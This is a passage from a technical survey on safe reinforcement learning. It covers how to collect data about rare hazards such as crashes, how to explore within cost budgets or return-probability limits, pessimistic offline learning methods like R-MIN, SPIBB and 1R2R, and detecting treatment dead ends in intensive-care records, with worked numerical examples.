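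Researchers have since taken up that use. University of Michigan Engineering (2026) reports that simulation data that better combines near misses with failures improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90%. The work included testing at the same urban track. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) likewise concentrates a driving policy's training on brief critical moments, arguing that hostile disturbances at every step would teach it unnecessary caution. If a learner's safety cost is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, a near miss has a cost of 0, so it is useful only for showing which states lead to crashes.

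### Finding a hazard and measuring it

These strategies differ most in what the collector must know beforehand:

| Strategy | Required knowledge | Can it find an unlisted hazard? | Main waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | None about the task or the hazard | Yes, if it leads to unfamiliar states | Harmless novelty |
| Reward-free exploration | A manageable set of states | Yes, if some policy reaches it often enough | States that affect neither reward nor cost |
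| Optimistic CVaR | A reward that reflects harm, and a risk level | Yes, if it lies on a promising route | Actions that take many trials to rule out |
| Rare-event oversampling | The event, its true probability and a simulator that can produce it | No | Events that turn out not to matter |

A curiosity-driven collector can use most of a batch exploring places that are new but harmless. Suppose the building with the two corridors also has 98 empty storerooms, and the collector spreads 1,000 episodes evenly over all 100 places. The risky corridor gets ten visits. If each visit has a 5% chance of a crash, the batch has a 60% chance of containing none. After those ten visits, the corridor's novelty bonus has shrunk, even though the collector has learned almost nothing about the danger. If a crash does occur, the wreck is a new state, so the bonus draws the agent back to it, which is useful in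 a simulator but dangerous elsewhere.

Feng and colleagues' method partly removes the need to list hazards. In one crash it generated, three cars boxed in the automated vehicle, a combination nobody had specified. But the method could only combine lane and speed changes, so it would not have found a danger caused by fog. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) makes the related criticism that rare-event simulation commonly relies on simplified probability models, which can make the simulated traffic less realistic.

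With a good simulator, it therefore seems sensible to use curiosity to find hazards, then measure those hazards by oversampling their triggers. *Learning from the Test* (2026) uses curiosity this way, applying an existing testing tool that varies the starting conditions and favours unfamiliar behaviour to find many different crashes. It keeps every recorded trajectory as a batch for offline training. The batch stores rewards but no separate safety cost, so training a learner with a cost budget would first require adding one.

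The experiments do not show which strategy collects the best batch for a learner with a safety budget. Lambert and colleagues left out safety costs, and Carrara and colleagues tested none of these strategies. A more informative test would hide a rare hazard among many harmless rooms, collect the same number of transitions with each strategy, and train the same budgeted learner on every batch.

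## Collecting data on danger without causing harm

The crashes in those experiments happened in simulators or involved virtual cars. On a real road, measuring a crash rate to within 20% still takes about 25 crashes, and each may injure someone. The policy that collects the most informative data can also perform very badly. According to *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), choosing actions uniformly at random is the best logging policy in the worst case for estimating other policies' rewards, but its own rewards can be arbitrarily low.

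A cost budget during collection limits the rate of harm but not the total. In the two-corridor example, a collector with β = 0.01 may take the risky corridor in one episode out of five. Recording 500 risky crossings then takes 2,500 episodes instead of 500, but the expected number of crashes is 25 either way. To reduce the total, the collector has to learn about danger from something other than violations, or accept a less precise estimate.

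### Exploring only where return is possible

Most exploration algorithms assume that some policy leads from any state to any other, so every mistake is reversible. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that physical systems rarely satisfy this assumption. A helicopter, for example, can't recover from a crash. They call an exploration policy δ-safe if, when the operator recalls the agent at a random moment, a return policy brings it home with probability at least δ. This probability accounts for both chance and the agent's uncertainty about its environment.

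Simpler definitions can count a dangerous situation as safe. Suppose a rover can enter a crater whose only exit is a gate that is equally likely to be always open or always locked. The rover has a 50% chance of getting out, but averaging the two possibilities gives a gate that opens on half of all attempts, so a rover that keeps trying appears certain to escape. Requiring only that a way home exists also fails. If one of two exits leads home and the other leads over a cliff, a rover that doesn't know which is which is still in danger.

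Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that they can compute. Their algorithm first finds the best return policy in the averaged model, subtracting a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. It then looks for the most informative exploration policy whose penalised chance of return is at least δ.

For a move that either always works or never does, and works with probability p under the current belief, the penalty is 2p(1 − p). At the gate this is 0.5 per attempt. The penalised value v of trying to leave therefore satisfies

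v = −0.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5v,

which gives v = 0. The algorithm treats the gate as no way home at all, although the true chance is 0.5. Half the penalty would have given exactly 0.5, and Moldovan and Abbeel also found the penalty about twice as large as it needed to be. The algorithm errs towards refusing moves that are safe enough.

They tested it on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it could not leave. They measured the data by how much it reduced the entropy, or uncertainty, of the rover's height map:

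| Required chance of return | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that used the averaged model without the penalty did as badly, even with a required chance of 0.98. Avoiding harm helped the rover collect data because getting stuck ended the collection. In a simulator that returned the rover to its starting point after each accident, the constraint would lose much of this advantage. The constraint also doesn't cover harm that leaves the agent able to move, such as when a car hits a pedestrian but can still drive.

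The rover could avoid craters because it measured slopes from a distance before driving onto them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) describes what this kind of inference requires when the agent does not know in advance which states are safe. The agent must start in states known to be safe, or it has no acceptable first move. Safety must also vary smoothly, so that the agent can use a measurement in one place to judge nearby places. If a safety score has to stay above 0 and can change by at most 1 per metre, a reading of 3 means that everything less than 3 metres away is safe. The agent must still check that it can reach those places and return.

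A safety cost that is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise gives no advance warning, because it stays at 0 until the crash. A designer who wants to learn about danger from a distance should therefore also record a graded quantity, such as slope, clearance or time to collision.

### Exploring within a cost budget

Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, add a budget to reward-free exploration, which gathers data before anyone has chosen a reward. Their method needs a baseline policy whose expected cost is at most β − κ, for some known margin κ. Without such a policy, they point out, nobody can guarantee safety from the first episode, because the agent knows nothing yet. In problems with a limited number of states, the exploration phase works as follows:

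1. Run the baseline policy and estimate the transition probabilities from the data.
2. For any policy, compute its estimated cost and a bound on the error of that estimate. Their sum is an upper limit on the policy's true cost.
3. Keep running the baseline until its own upper limit is below β − κ/2.
4. From then on, run the policy with the largest error bound among those whose upper limit is within β, and update the estimates after each episode.
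5. Stop when the largest error bound in that group is small enough.

In the planning phase, someone supplies a reward and a cost budget, which may differ from the budget used during exploration. The algorithm then uses the data it already has to compute the best policy whose upper limit on cost is within this budget.

Data from a safe policy can supply accurate estimates for policies too dangerous to run, because a safe policy may contain a small share of a dangerous one. Suppose a mixture takes the risky corridor in 20% of its episodes and has an error bound of 0.001. Huang and colleagues choose their bound so that its value for a mixture is at least the weighted average of its values for the parts. The error for always taking the risky corridor is then at most 0.001/0.2 = 0.005.

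The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, every policy run during exploration has an expected cost within β. The final policy also meets its own budget and earns within ε of the best policy that does. Let Δ be the difference between β and the cost of the safest possible policy, and scale rewards and costs so that an episode's total is at most 1. For S states, A actions and H steps, the sufficient number of episodes is as follows, up to constants and logarithms:

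| Where the budget applies | Sufficient episodes |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | HS²A / ε² |
| Exploration only | (HS²A / Δ²) × (1/ε² + 1/κ²) |
| Exploration and planning | (HS²A / Δ²) × (1/(ε²Δ_min²) + 1/κ²) |

Δ_min is the smallest value that Δ can take for any budget in either phase. "Nearly no additional" means that the number of episodes grows with S, A, H and 1/ε as it would without a budget, but it is also multiplied by factors that depend on the safety margins. In the two-corridor example Δ is 0.01, so a budget during exploration multiplies the first term by 10,000, and the same budget during planning multiplies it by another 10,000. These are upper bounds, and the corridors need only five times as many episodes for the same number of risky crossings. Even so, the title is a very poor guide to how many episodes a real project would need.

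The guarantee of "zero constraint violation" limits only the expected cost, so crashes can still happen. Establishing the baseline's margin below the cost limit also requires evidence, and the 299 crash-free trips that support a limit of 0.01 have to come before exploration begins.

### When the informative action is the unsafe one

*SaVeR* (Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak, 2024) reports a much less encouraging result. Its collector gathers data to estimate the value of a given target policy as precisely as possible. Every action has a safety score, where higher is better, and the collector's running total must stay above a fixed percentage of the total a known baseline would have scored.

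The counterexample has one state and three actions. The baseline action scores 0.5, a second action scores slightly more, and the rewards of both hardly vary. The third action scores 0, but its reward varies widely, so it needs the most sampling.

Suppose the required percentage is 90%, so the second action's score is 0.6, and the target policy uses all three actions equally often. An unconstrained collector would take about 89% of its samples from the third action. A safe collector must average a score of at least 0.45, so it can take at most 25% of its samples from the third action, and only if it takes the rest from the second. With the same number of samples, the safe collector's mean squared error is about 3.3 times the unconstrained collector's.

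Mukherjee and colleagues call a collector efficient if the difference between its error and the unconstrained collector's shrinks as 1/n^1.5, where n is the number of samples. In the example, both errors shrink as 1/n but with different constants, so their difference also shrinks only as 1/n, and no safe algorithm can do better. The safe estimate keeps improving, but it always needs about 3.3 times as much data as the unconstrained one to reach the same error.

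For problems that meet a further condition, which rules out such cases, they give an algorithm that comes close to the best safe collector. It uses the baseline whenever the running total is too low and more informative policies otherwise, so careful episodes can offset a dangerous one later. That is reasonable for web marketing, one of their motivating examples, but not for a hospital, where good results can't make up for an injury.

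Zhu and Kveton (2021), in *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, ask how best to use the risk an operator allows. Their logging policy must earn at least a set fraction of the current production policy's reward. A common approach is to follow the production policy most of the time and choose actions uniformly at random otherwise. Zhu and Kveton show that this can waste exploration on actions the production policy already takes often.

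In their example, the production policy uses three actions 10%, 30% and 60% of the time, and each action must keep at least 80% of its original share. Uniform mixing can raise the rarest action to 20.5% at most. Their "water-filling" method first scales every share down to 80% of its original value, giving 8%, 24% and 48%. It then adds the remaining 20% to the smallest shares until they are level, giving 26%, 26% and 48%. The rarest action gets about a quarter more data than under uniform mixing, with the same guarantee.

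The guarantee depends on rewards between 0 and 1, so an untried action earns at least 0. A designer could apply it to a crash cost c by using 1 − c as the reward. If the production policy never crashes, a required fraction of 80% would permit crashes in 20% of episodes. Limiting crashes to 1% of episodes requires a fraction of 99%. That leaves only 1% of episodes to redistribute, which raises the rarest action's share from 10% to only 10.9%.

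These results are consistent with one another. Huang and colleagues compare how data requirements grow and ignore factors that depend on the safety margin, so a permanent factor of 3.3 would still count as "nearly no additional" in their sense. *SaVeR* defines efficiency strictly enough for that factor to matter. Zhu and Kveton compare safe logging policies only with one another, which shows how to collect data within a safety limit but not how much the limit reduces efficiency. At β = 0, the margin Δ is also zero, so the theorem of Huang and colleagues no longer applies. The collector may then never risk a crash, so it cannot measure the crash rate by causing crashes, however long it runs.

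### Repeated small deployments

Many organisations deploy a policy, record what happens and train the next one on the enlarged batch. In *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search*, Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna (2024) use this cycle to widen the batch gradually. In each round, they fit a model of the environment to the batch and use it to train ten policies. The training rewards policies for following different paths from the same starting state, while a safety rule limits how far they can stray. One policy is trained without the diversity reward and is used to measure performance.

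They tested two safety rules on a simulator of an industrial plant. In the first test, the policies had to keep three controls between 30 and 70 on a scale of 0 to 100. Operating cost (the negative of the reward, not a safety cost) fell over four rounds from 216.5 to 182.7 with diversity and to 188.9 without it. The two final figures have standard errors of 1.2 and 4.8, so the difference could easily be noise. At the end of the first round, diversity had brought no advantage.

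The second rule penalised actions that were unlikely under a model of the logged behaviour. As the batch became more varied, this rule allowed a wider range of actions, so the policies could gradually move away from the original data. Operating cost fell from 234.0 to 194.0 over three rounds with diversity and to 196.8 without it.

Najib and colleagues did not count safety violations in either test. The first rule keeps the controls within safe limits by design, but experts must know those limits and exactly how actions change the controls. The second treats familiar actions as safe, which is reliable only if the actions in the original logs were safe.

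A single policy can also collect data around the edge of what is known. Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Offline Pessimism*, train one in a simulator and then freeze it, so that engineers can test exactly the behaviour they will deploy. The method assumes a function U(s) that gives an upper limit on the simulator's error in each state. The designer picks a moderate level, U_mid, and adds this bonus to the reward for a step Δs:

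tanh(U_mid − U) (∇U · Δs) + (1 − |tanh(U − U_mid)|) (W∇U · Δs).

The gradient ∇U points in the direction where uncertainty rises fastest, so the first term rewards moving outwards when U is below the target and moving back when U is above it. In two dimensions, W rotates the gradient by 90 degrees, so the second term rewards moving along the edge, where U equals the target. Without the second term, the agent would get no reward for moving once it reached the edge, because the first term is zero there.

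In the test, the agent was a point that had 60 steps to move across a square to a goal, with an uncertain region in the way. Over five training runs, the share of time it spent near the edge rose from about 0.1 to above 0.75, while the rate of unsafe transitions fell to zero. It still reached the goal in nearly every episode. An agent that earned a bonus just for being near the edge went there and stayed around one spot.

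The experiment is small, and Roknilamouki and colleagues specified U with a formula instead of estimating it. They did not train a new policy on the collected data, so we don't know how much the data would help. In more than two dimensions, the agent can move along an edge in many ways and may keep circling one narrow loop. Their proofs also assume that the agent can't get permanently stuck, an assumption Moldovan and Abbeel reject for physical systems. Uncertainty is also not the same as danger, since the edge of the data may be harmless or dangerous.

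### Simulators and supervisors

Collecting data in a simulator avoids real harm, but the simulator may misestimate the danger. Suppose its crash rate in the risky corridor is 2% when the true rate is 5%. With β = 0.01, a policy trained in the simulator would take the risky corridor in half of its episodes, at a true cost of 0.025.

Roknilamouki and colleagues note that nobody can compute the simulator's error directly, because the real transition probabilities are unknown. They suggest calibrating U against held-out real data and adding a safety margin. This calibration is probably least reliable in dangerous regions, where real data is scarcest.

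A human supervisor can prevent harm in the real environment, but the harm they prevent is then missing from the batch. Suppose 1,000 episodes approach a hazard and 300 would end in a crash. The supervisor stops 400 of them, including all 300 that would crash. The batch then contains no crashes, so a learner that treats each stop as an ordinary end of an episode estimates the safety cost of the approach as zero, and more supervised data would make it more confident in that estimate. Without the supervisor, the policy crashes in 30% of these approaches.

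Deleting the stopped episodes doesn't help, because the other 600 contain no crashes either. Counting every stop as a crash gives a cost of 0.4, a cautious estimate that may rule out useful behaviour. The true cost depends on what would have happened after each stop, which the batch doesn't contain.

If the harm is minor, the supervisor can let a random tenth of the flagged episodes continue. About 40 would continue, and about 30 of these would end in a violation. Weighting each violation by 10 gives an estimate of 300/1,000 = 0.3, from 30 violations instead of 300. If the harm is serious, engineers can instead replay the stopped episodes in a simulator, with the reservations above. In both cases the log must mark each intervention and record the state, the action the policy was about to take and what the supervisor did instead. Learning from logs without these marks is harder.

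### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on how bad the harm could be and whether anyone could undo it. A reasonable procedure is:

1. **Ask whether the learner needs to measure the danger.** If the final policy can stay away from the hazard, good data on the safe alternative and a pessimistic learner may be enough.
2. **Set a limit on total harm for the whole collection.** A per-episode budget does not provide one.
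3. **Choose a method by the worst plausible outcome**, using the table below.
4. **Collect in small rounds.** After each one, compare the recorded costs and interventions with what the model predicted, and stop if there were clearly more.

| Worst plausible outcome | Can anyone undo it? | Method |
|---|---|---|
| A robot knocks over an empty box | Yes | Explore within a cost budget from a known baseline, and let some flagged episodes continue |
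| A rover gets stuck for good | No | Allow only exploration with a high chance of return |
| A machine needs expensive repairs | Yes | Deploy fixed, tested policies near the edge of the data, with a supervisor who stops every dangerous episode |
| A person dies or suffers permanent injury | No | Use simulators, existing accident records and ordinary careful operation, and never explore the hazard deliberately |

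When the severity is unknown, the collector should start with the last row and move to a less strict one only if evidence shows that the harm is milder. For the second row, the required chance of return should depend on how serious a loss would be. A chance of 0.98 still strands the rover on up to one recall in fifty, which might be acceptable to a team with a hundred cheap rovers but probably not to a team with only one.

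## Training a policy that does not mistake missing data for safety

The same log can produce a safe or a dangerous policy, depending on the learner. Suppose a delivery robot starts each trip at a loading bay, where it can cross a yard or climb a ramp. The log contains 400 yard crossings, each with a reward of 0.5 and no crash. It also contains 120 climbs, which earn no reward themselves. A supervisor took over at the top in 112 of them, so the robot descended the far side alone only 8 times, each with a reward of 1 and no crash.

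With a discount factor of 0.9, an ordinary learner values the ramp at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the yard at 0.5. It estimates a cost of zero for both, so it sends the robot up the ramp on every trip. If one unsupervised descent in ten ends in a crash, so will 10% of trips. A learner that gives little weight to a record of eight descents would choose the yard.

### Lower rewards and higher costs

Pessimism means lowering reward estimates but raising cost estimates, so a designer who reuses a pessimistic reward algorithm for the cost has to change the sign. Otherwise the algorithm lowers the cost estimates too, which makes unfamiliar actions look even safer.

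Being pessimistic only about reward can also fail. Suppose 8 of the 400 trips across the yard had ended in a crash, so the estimated cost of crossing it is 0.02, and the budget is 0.01. The ramp now has a very low estimated reward, but its estimated cost is still zero, so the learner sends the robot up the ramp on half of all trips to bring the average cost down to the budget. If the learner were pessimistic about cost too, it would find no acceptable policy, and the designer would know that the log was inadequate.

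### R-MIN

The simplest pessimistic rule is R-MIN, which Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, obtained by inverting an exploration algorithm called R-MAX. R-MAX gives rarely tried actions the best possible value so that an agent will try them, and R-MIN gives them the worst. If N(s, a) is the number of times a pair appears in the batch and N_min is a threshold, then

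Q(s, a) = R_min / (1 − γ) when N(s, a) ≤ N_min,

Q(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′) otherwise,

where the sum runs over next states and actions. Here r̂ and P̂ are the average reward and the transition frequencies in the batch, and R_min is the lowest possible reward for one step. An agent that received R_min at every step forever would have a return of R_min/(1 − γ), so no true value can be lower.

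The formula covers rewards, and its counterpart for a safety cost is the highest possible total cost. For the robot, this is 1, because a crash ends the trip. If a cost of up to 1 could recur at every step, the highest total would be 1/(1 − γ), or 10.

With a threshold of 50 and rewards no lower than −1, the estimates for the robot are:

| Action | Count | Ordinary reward value | R-MIN reward value | R-MIN cost |
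|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the yard | 400 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Climb the ramp | 120 | 0.9 | 0.9 × (−10) = −9 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Descend | 8 | 1 | −10 | 1 |

Climbing has plenty of data, and its value falls only because of what comes next. Scholl and colleagues therefore stress that the learner must apply the rule in every round of value updates. If the learner applied it only after the last round, climbing would keep its value of 0.9, and the robot would climb and run into the problem at the top.

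One weakness is that the correction disappears entirely at the 51st visit. An action that crashes 2% of the time, twice the budget, has a 36% chance of not crashing in 51 visits, and R-MIN would then estimate its cost at zero. The rule also can't rank actions in a state where every action is rare, because all of them get the same value. The designer needs a fallback for these states, such as stopping and calling the supervisor.

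### Penalties that shrink with more data

A smoother approach reduces the estimated reward of each pair by

κ / √N(s, a),

where the designer chooses κ. For a safety cost, the learner adds the penalty instead. The following table compares the two rules for an action with no recorded crashes. The last column gives the highest crash probability still compatible with the record at the 95% level, from the missed-event formula used earlier to size the batch.

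| Crash-free visits | R-MIN cost, threshold 50 | Cost with penalty, κ = 1 | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.058 |
| 299 | 0 | 0.058 | 0.010 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.001 |

A penalty that shrinks with the square root of the number of visits suits ordinary averages, whose standard errors shrink at the same rate, but it suits rare crashes less well. With κ = 1, an action needs 10,000 crash-free visits before its estimated cost falls to 0.01, although 299 would justify that figure. Lowering κ to 0.17 brings the estimate to about 0.01 at 299 visits, but makes the penalty for the robot's eight descents far too small, at 0.06 instead of 0.31. Using the upper limit directly therefore seems better for a crash cost.

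Other methods base the penalty on the estimated variance of an action's value. These methods need a prior assumption about unseen outcomes, because the recorded costs of 50 crash-free visits don't vary. When Scholl and colleagues tested one such method, DUIPI, its policy sometimes chose actions that never appeared in the data. They had to set the probability of those actions to zero, which improved its performance considerably.

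A second family of methods restricts the policy instead of adjusting the estimates. SPIBB, for example, copies the logging policy's action probabilities for every state-action pair whose count is at or below the threshold. This stops the new policy from favoring actions with little data, but it also preserves any risks the logging policy took with those actions. A variant lets the new policy choose such actions less often than the logging policy did, but never more often.

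In this family of methods, "safe" means that the new policy is unlikely to be much worse than the logging policy. A policy that is safe in this sense may still exceed a cost budget. Even this guarantee requires a lot of data. For ten states, four actions and γ = 0.9, the published bound for SPIBB requires about 4.6 million visits to each state-action pair whose probability may change, to keep the loss below a tenth of the maximum value with 95% confidence. Scholl and colleagues showed that the safety proof for a softer version of SPIBB relied on an assumption that fails in some problems at every discount factor.

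### Learning about rare losses

A penalty for missing data doesn't make a policy avoid losses that are well recorded but rare. *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause, 2021) introduced the O-RAAC algorithm, which treats missing data and rare losses as separate problems. One network learns the whole distribution of returns for each action, from which the algorithm computes the CVaR. A second imitates the logged actions, and a third makes limited adjustments to the imitated action to raise its CVaR.

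They used public recordings of three simulated robots controlled by policies of medium or expert quality. To create a rare loss, they added a random penalty to the rewards. Whenever the half-cheetah robot ran too fast, or the walker or hopper leaned too far, there was a 10% chance of losing between 30 and 70 points. Most of the recorded data lay in these risky regions, so the batches contained plenty of losses. These are the average returns over the worst tenth of episodes:

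| Recording | Logging policy | Imitation only | No imitation | O-RAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 9 | 10 | −55 | 214 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 100 | 260 | 3 | 595 |
| Walker, medium | −56 | −84 | 55 | 751 |
| Walker, expert | 1,028 | 345 | 54 | 1,172 |
| Hopper, medium | 674 | 727 | 71 | 1,416 |
| Hopper, expert | 827 | 774 | 474 | 980 |

The version without imitation was also trained to optimize CVaR, but it usually did worse than the logging policy. Making a learner averse to recorded losses evidently does not keep it from misjudging actions that are missing from the batch.

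Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, handle both problems with one mechanism. Their algorithm, 1R2R, trains several models of the environment on the batch and then trains the policy on simulated experience. At each simulated step it does the following:

1. Draw a set of possible next states from the models.
2. Estimate the value of each one.
3. Give more weight to the worst, for example by keeping only the lowest fifth.
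4. Continue the simulation from a state drawn with those weights.

Suppose all the models predict that a familiar action leads to a state worth 10 nine times out of ten and to a state worth 0 otherwise. The action's average value is 9, and the worst two of ten typical draws average 5. For an unfamiliar action, half the models predict a state worth 4 and half a state worth 16. The average is 10, so an ordinary learner chooses this action, but the worst two draws average 4, so 1R2R chooses the familiar one. Averaging the worst draws accounts for both the randomness of the familiar action and the models' disagreement about the unfamiliar one. However, if no recorded transition contains a loss, all the models may predict that losses don't happen, and 1R2R could then miss the risk.

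In the tests, a policy that acted at random collected the data for a currency-trading task with random exchange rates. The data for an HIV treatment task followed the benchmark's "replay" format, which keeps the experience an agent gathers while it is still learning. Other data came from walking robots disturbed by random forces that could make them fall. The trading and HIV data probably included many bad outcomes, because one came from random trading and the other included early training.

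1R2R was among the best methods for the worst tenth of episodes in the trading and HIV tasks. It also led on the robot tasks with disturbances, except when the batch combined medium and expert behaviour, where several risk-neutral methods beat it. O-RAAC did poorly throughout, probably because imitation helps much less when the logging policy is random or half-trained. The original O-RAAC tests used only medium and expert recordings. Rigter and colleagues also tuned each algorithm by running its policies in the environment, which would be unsafe with real patients.

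Both algorithms rely on estimates of the worst outcomes, which may themselves be wrong. Yoo and Woo (2025), in *Model Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore consider the worst CVaR among all return distributions close to the estimated one. If only the mean μ and standard deviation σ are certain, the worst possible CVaR is

μ − σ √((1 − τ)/τ).

With μ = 10, σ = 2 and τ = 0.1, the worst-case CVaR is 4, whereas a normal distribution would have a CVaR of about 6.5. The algorithm trains several networks to estimate the returns, and the more they disagree, the further it moves from its own estimate towards the worst case.

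Yoo and Woo report that their method reduced risk by 11.2% to 18.5% in a currency-trading test, compared with the best baseline, an existing algorithm that they adapted. In the main results, the worst half of outcomes averaged 557 with the new method and 454 with the baseline, a gap of 18.5% of the higher score. A second risk measure gives about 20%, so the source of the 11.2% is unclear. The score of 557 has a standard deviation of 173 over five training runs. In a lower-risk stock-trading test, the two methods scored almost the same, at 31.2 and 30.9. In a drone test, the new method reduced collisions from 14.8% of flights to 11.6%.

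The trading batch contained many losses. The worst half of the logging policy's outcomes averaged −99.9, where −100 appears to mean losing the entire balance. O-RAAC also scored −99.9, which illustrates the danger of staying close to logged behavior when that behavior is reckless.

Some theory combines the two kinds of caution. *Pessimism Meets Risk* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) proves data requirements for two pessimistic algorithms that optimise entropic risk when transitions and rewards are linear in known features. But none of these studies shows that a learner can estimate the size of a loss that its batch doesn't contain.

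### Staying safe without a cost signal

A learner may not need to know the size of a loss if it can avoid it. The best evidence for this comes from *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained about 16,000 policies, many of them with the true rewards deliberately replaced by zeros, replaced by random values or reversed in sign. On several datasets from a hopping robot, pessimistic algorithms still learned to move forward and kept the robot from falling for longer than the policy that collected the data.

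In a small grid world example, an agent has to reach a key and avoid lava. Recordings stopped early if the agent touched the lava, while an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. The learner started from the lowest possible values and applied a penalty proportional to 1/√n, so it treated a recording that stopped early as if the worst return followed. It learned to reach the key even when trained with any of the three wrong rewards. A policy that imitated the data failed because copying a logged action does not ensure that the next state also has good data.

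Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner behaves as if it had a hidden safety cost, which is 1 for any pair outside the batch's coverage and 0 inside it, with a budget of zero. The policy then stays in safe states with high probability under these conditions:

- The batch covers only safe states.
- Some safe policy can remain within that coverage in the long run, not only for the next step.
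- The batch is large enough and the learner pessimistic enough.

The logging policy doesn't have to be safe, since someone can remove the unsafe states from the data afterwards. In the robot recordings, this meant deleting the transitions in which the robot fell. Otherwise, the agent could have fallen and still stayed within the data.

Li and colleagues also tested the idea on 16 datasets from a safety benchmark in which simulated vehicles push objects, press buttons, drive in circles or travel to a goal. They deleted every transition with a nonzero cost and trained two ordinary pessimistic algorithms on the rest. These algorithms performed comparably to the best specialised safe algorithm for each task, which used the full data and the cost limit. Costs were generally low except in the circle tasks, where the specialised algorithms also performed poorly.

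They call these results preliminary. They ran three seeds per setting and chose the best settings by how safe and rewarding the trained policies were. The learner received no cost signal, but the filter used one, so the experiment still depended on accurate cost labels.

Filtering is also risky when outcomes are random. If an action crashes in 50 of 1,000 recorded attempts, deleting the crashes leaves 950 successes, and the action looks familiar and safe. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the recorded next states follow the true probabilities.

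Safe data alone don't guarantee a useful policy. For the hopping robot, longer recordings usually had higher returns, so a policy that stayed within the data also did well. The half-cheetah recordings all had the same length, and policies trained on them with wrong rewards mostly did no better than policies trained by imitation.

The effect was weaker in batches recorded from many different policies. There, algorithms given wrong rewards generally did worse than those given the true ones, because only some of the many ways to stay within the data were good. A batch collected under many budgets includes bold behaviour, so a policy can stay within it and still be dangerous unless the costs are accurate. When nobody can label harm reliably, a narrow batch of careful behaviour may be safer.

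### What pessimism costs

Pessimism can keep a policy away from unfamiliar regions, but it can't find the best route through them. If the robot's descent were harmless, choosing the yard would lose 0.4 in value on every trip. The loss would persist because the deployed robot would record only yard crossings, so later batches would still contain just eight descents.

Pessimism also cannot correct false safety labels. Suppose the log had 10,000 descents but the crash sensor was broken, so every recorded cost was zero. With κ = 1, the penalised cost of descending would be 1/√10,000 = 0.01, which is within the budget. More data from the same sensor would lower the penalised cost further.

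## Working from logs that cannot be extended

Nobody can add to a closed hospital archive or the log of a retired machine. How much a designer can learn about danger from such a log depends largely on how many safety violations it contains. Many violations can show which states lead to harm, but a handful may be enough only in some tasks. If the log contains none, the designer needs another source of information, such as a written safety rule.

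### Many violations: dead ends in intensive care

Intensive-care records contain many deaths. In *Medical Dead-ends*, Fatemi and colleagues (2021) use these records to look for dead ends, the medical version of infeasible states, where a patient will die whatever the doctors do next. They also look for treatments that tend to lead to dead ends.

Suppose death has a cost of 1, everything else costs 0 and later costs are not discounted. The lowest probability of death that the doctors can still achieve after giving treatment a in state s is

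D(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) min D(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over next states and the minimum over the treatments a′ available there. D is 1 once the patient has died and 0 once the patient has gone home. In a dead end, D is 1 for every treatment. If a treatment leads to a dead end 30% of the time, its D is at least 0.3. A cautious policy can then limit the probability of choosing each treatment to 1 − D, which is at most 0.7 here and falls to 0 for a treatment that always leads to a dead end.

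This rule only discourages treatments and doesn't identify the best one. That is sensible for a fixed log, which may contain good evidence that a treatment is dangerous even when it contains little evidence for the alternatives.

Killian and colleagues (2023) developed a risk-sensitive successor. Using CVaR at τ = 0.1 instead of the average raises the score of a patient with a 5% risk of death from 0.05 to 0.5, which is enough to trigger an alarm set at 0.5. The method therefore warns earlier, but more of its warnings are false.

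The minimum in the formula is unreliable when it rests on few patients. If, in some state, all 197 patients on the usual treatments died but three patients on an unusual drug survived, the estimate of D for that drug is 0, so the state doesn't count as a dead end. Yet even if the drug's true death rate were 50%, three out of three patients would survive one time in eight. The opposite mistake is also possible, because patients in a state that looks hopeless under every recorded treatment might respond to one that nobody tried.

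Hidden confounding is harder to deal with. It arises when doctors choose treatments using something they can see but the record omits. Suppose 1,000 patients look identical on file, but 200 of them are severely ill in a way that is obvious at the bedside. A drug reduces the death rate from 50% to 40% in the severe cases and from 5% to 4% in the mild ones. Doctors give it to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones:

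| Treatment | Severe cases | Mild cases | Expected deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 180 | 80 | 75.2 | 28.9% |
| No drug | 20 | 720 | 46 | 6.2% |

The drug helps everyone, yet patients who receive it die almost five times as often, so a learner would flag it as dangerous. With ten times as many records, the learner would reach the same wrong conclusion with more confidence. Pessimism about rare treatments wouldn't help, because neither option is rare. Flags on states are somewhat more trustworthy than flags on treatments. About 12% of these patients die under current care, and that figure is correct regardless of what the doctors saw, but it doesn't show that another treatment would have failed. A flagged treatment is therefore a reason for a clinician to review the case, not proof that the treatment did harm.

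### Few violations: the safest fifth of a benchmark

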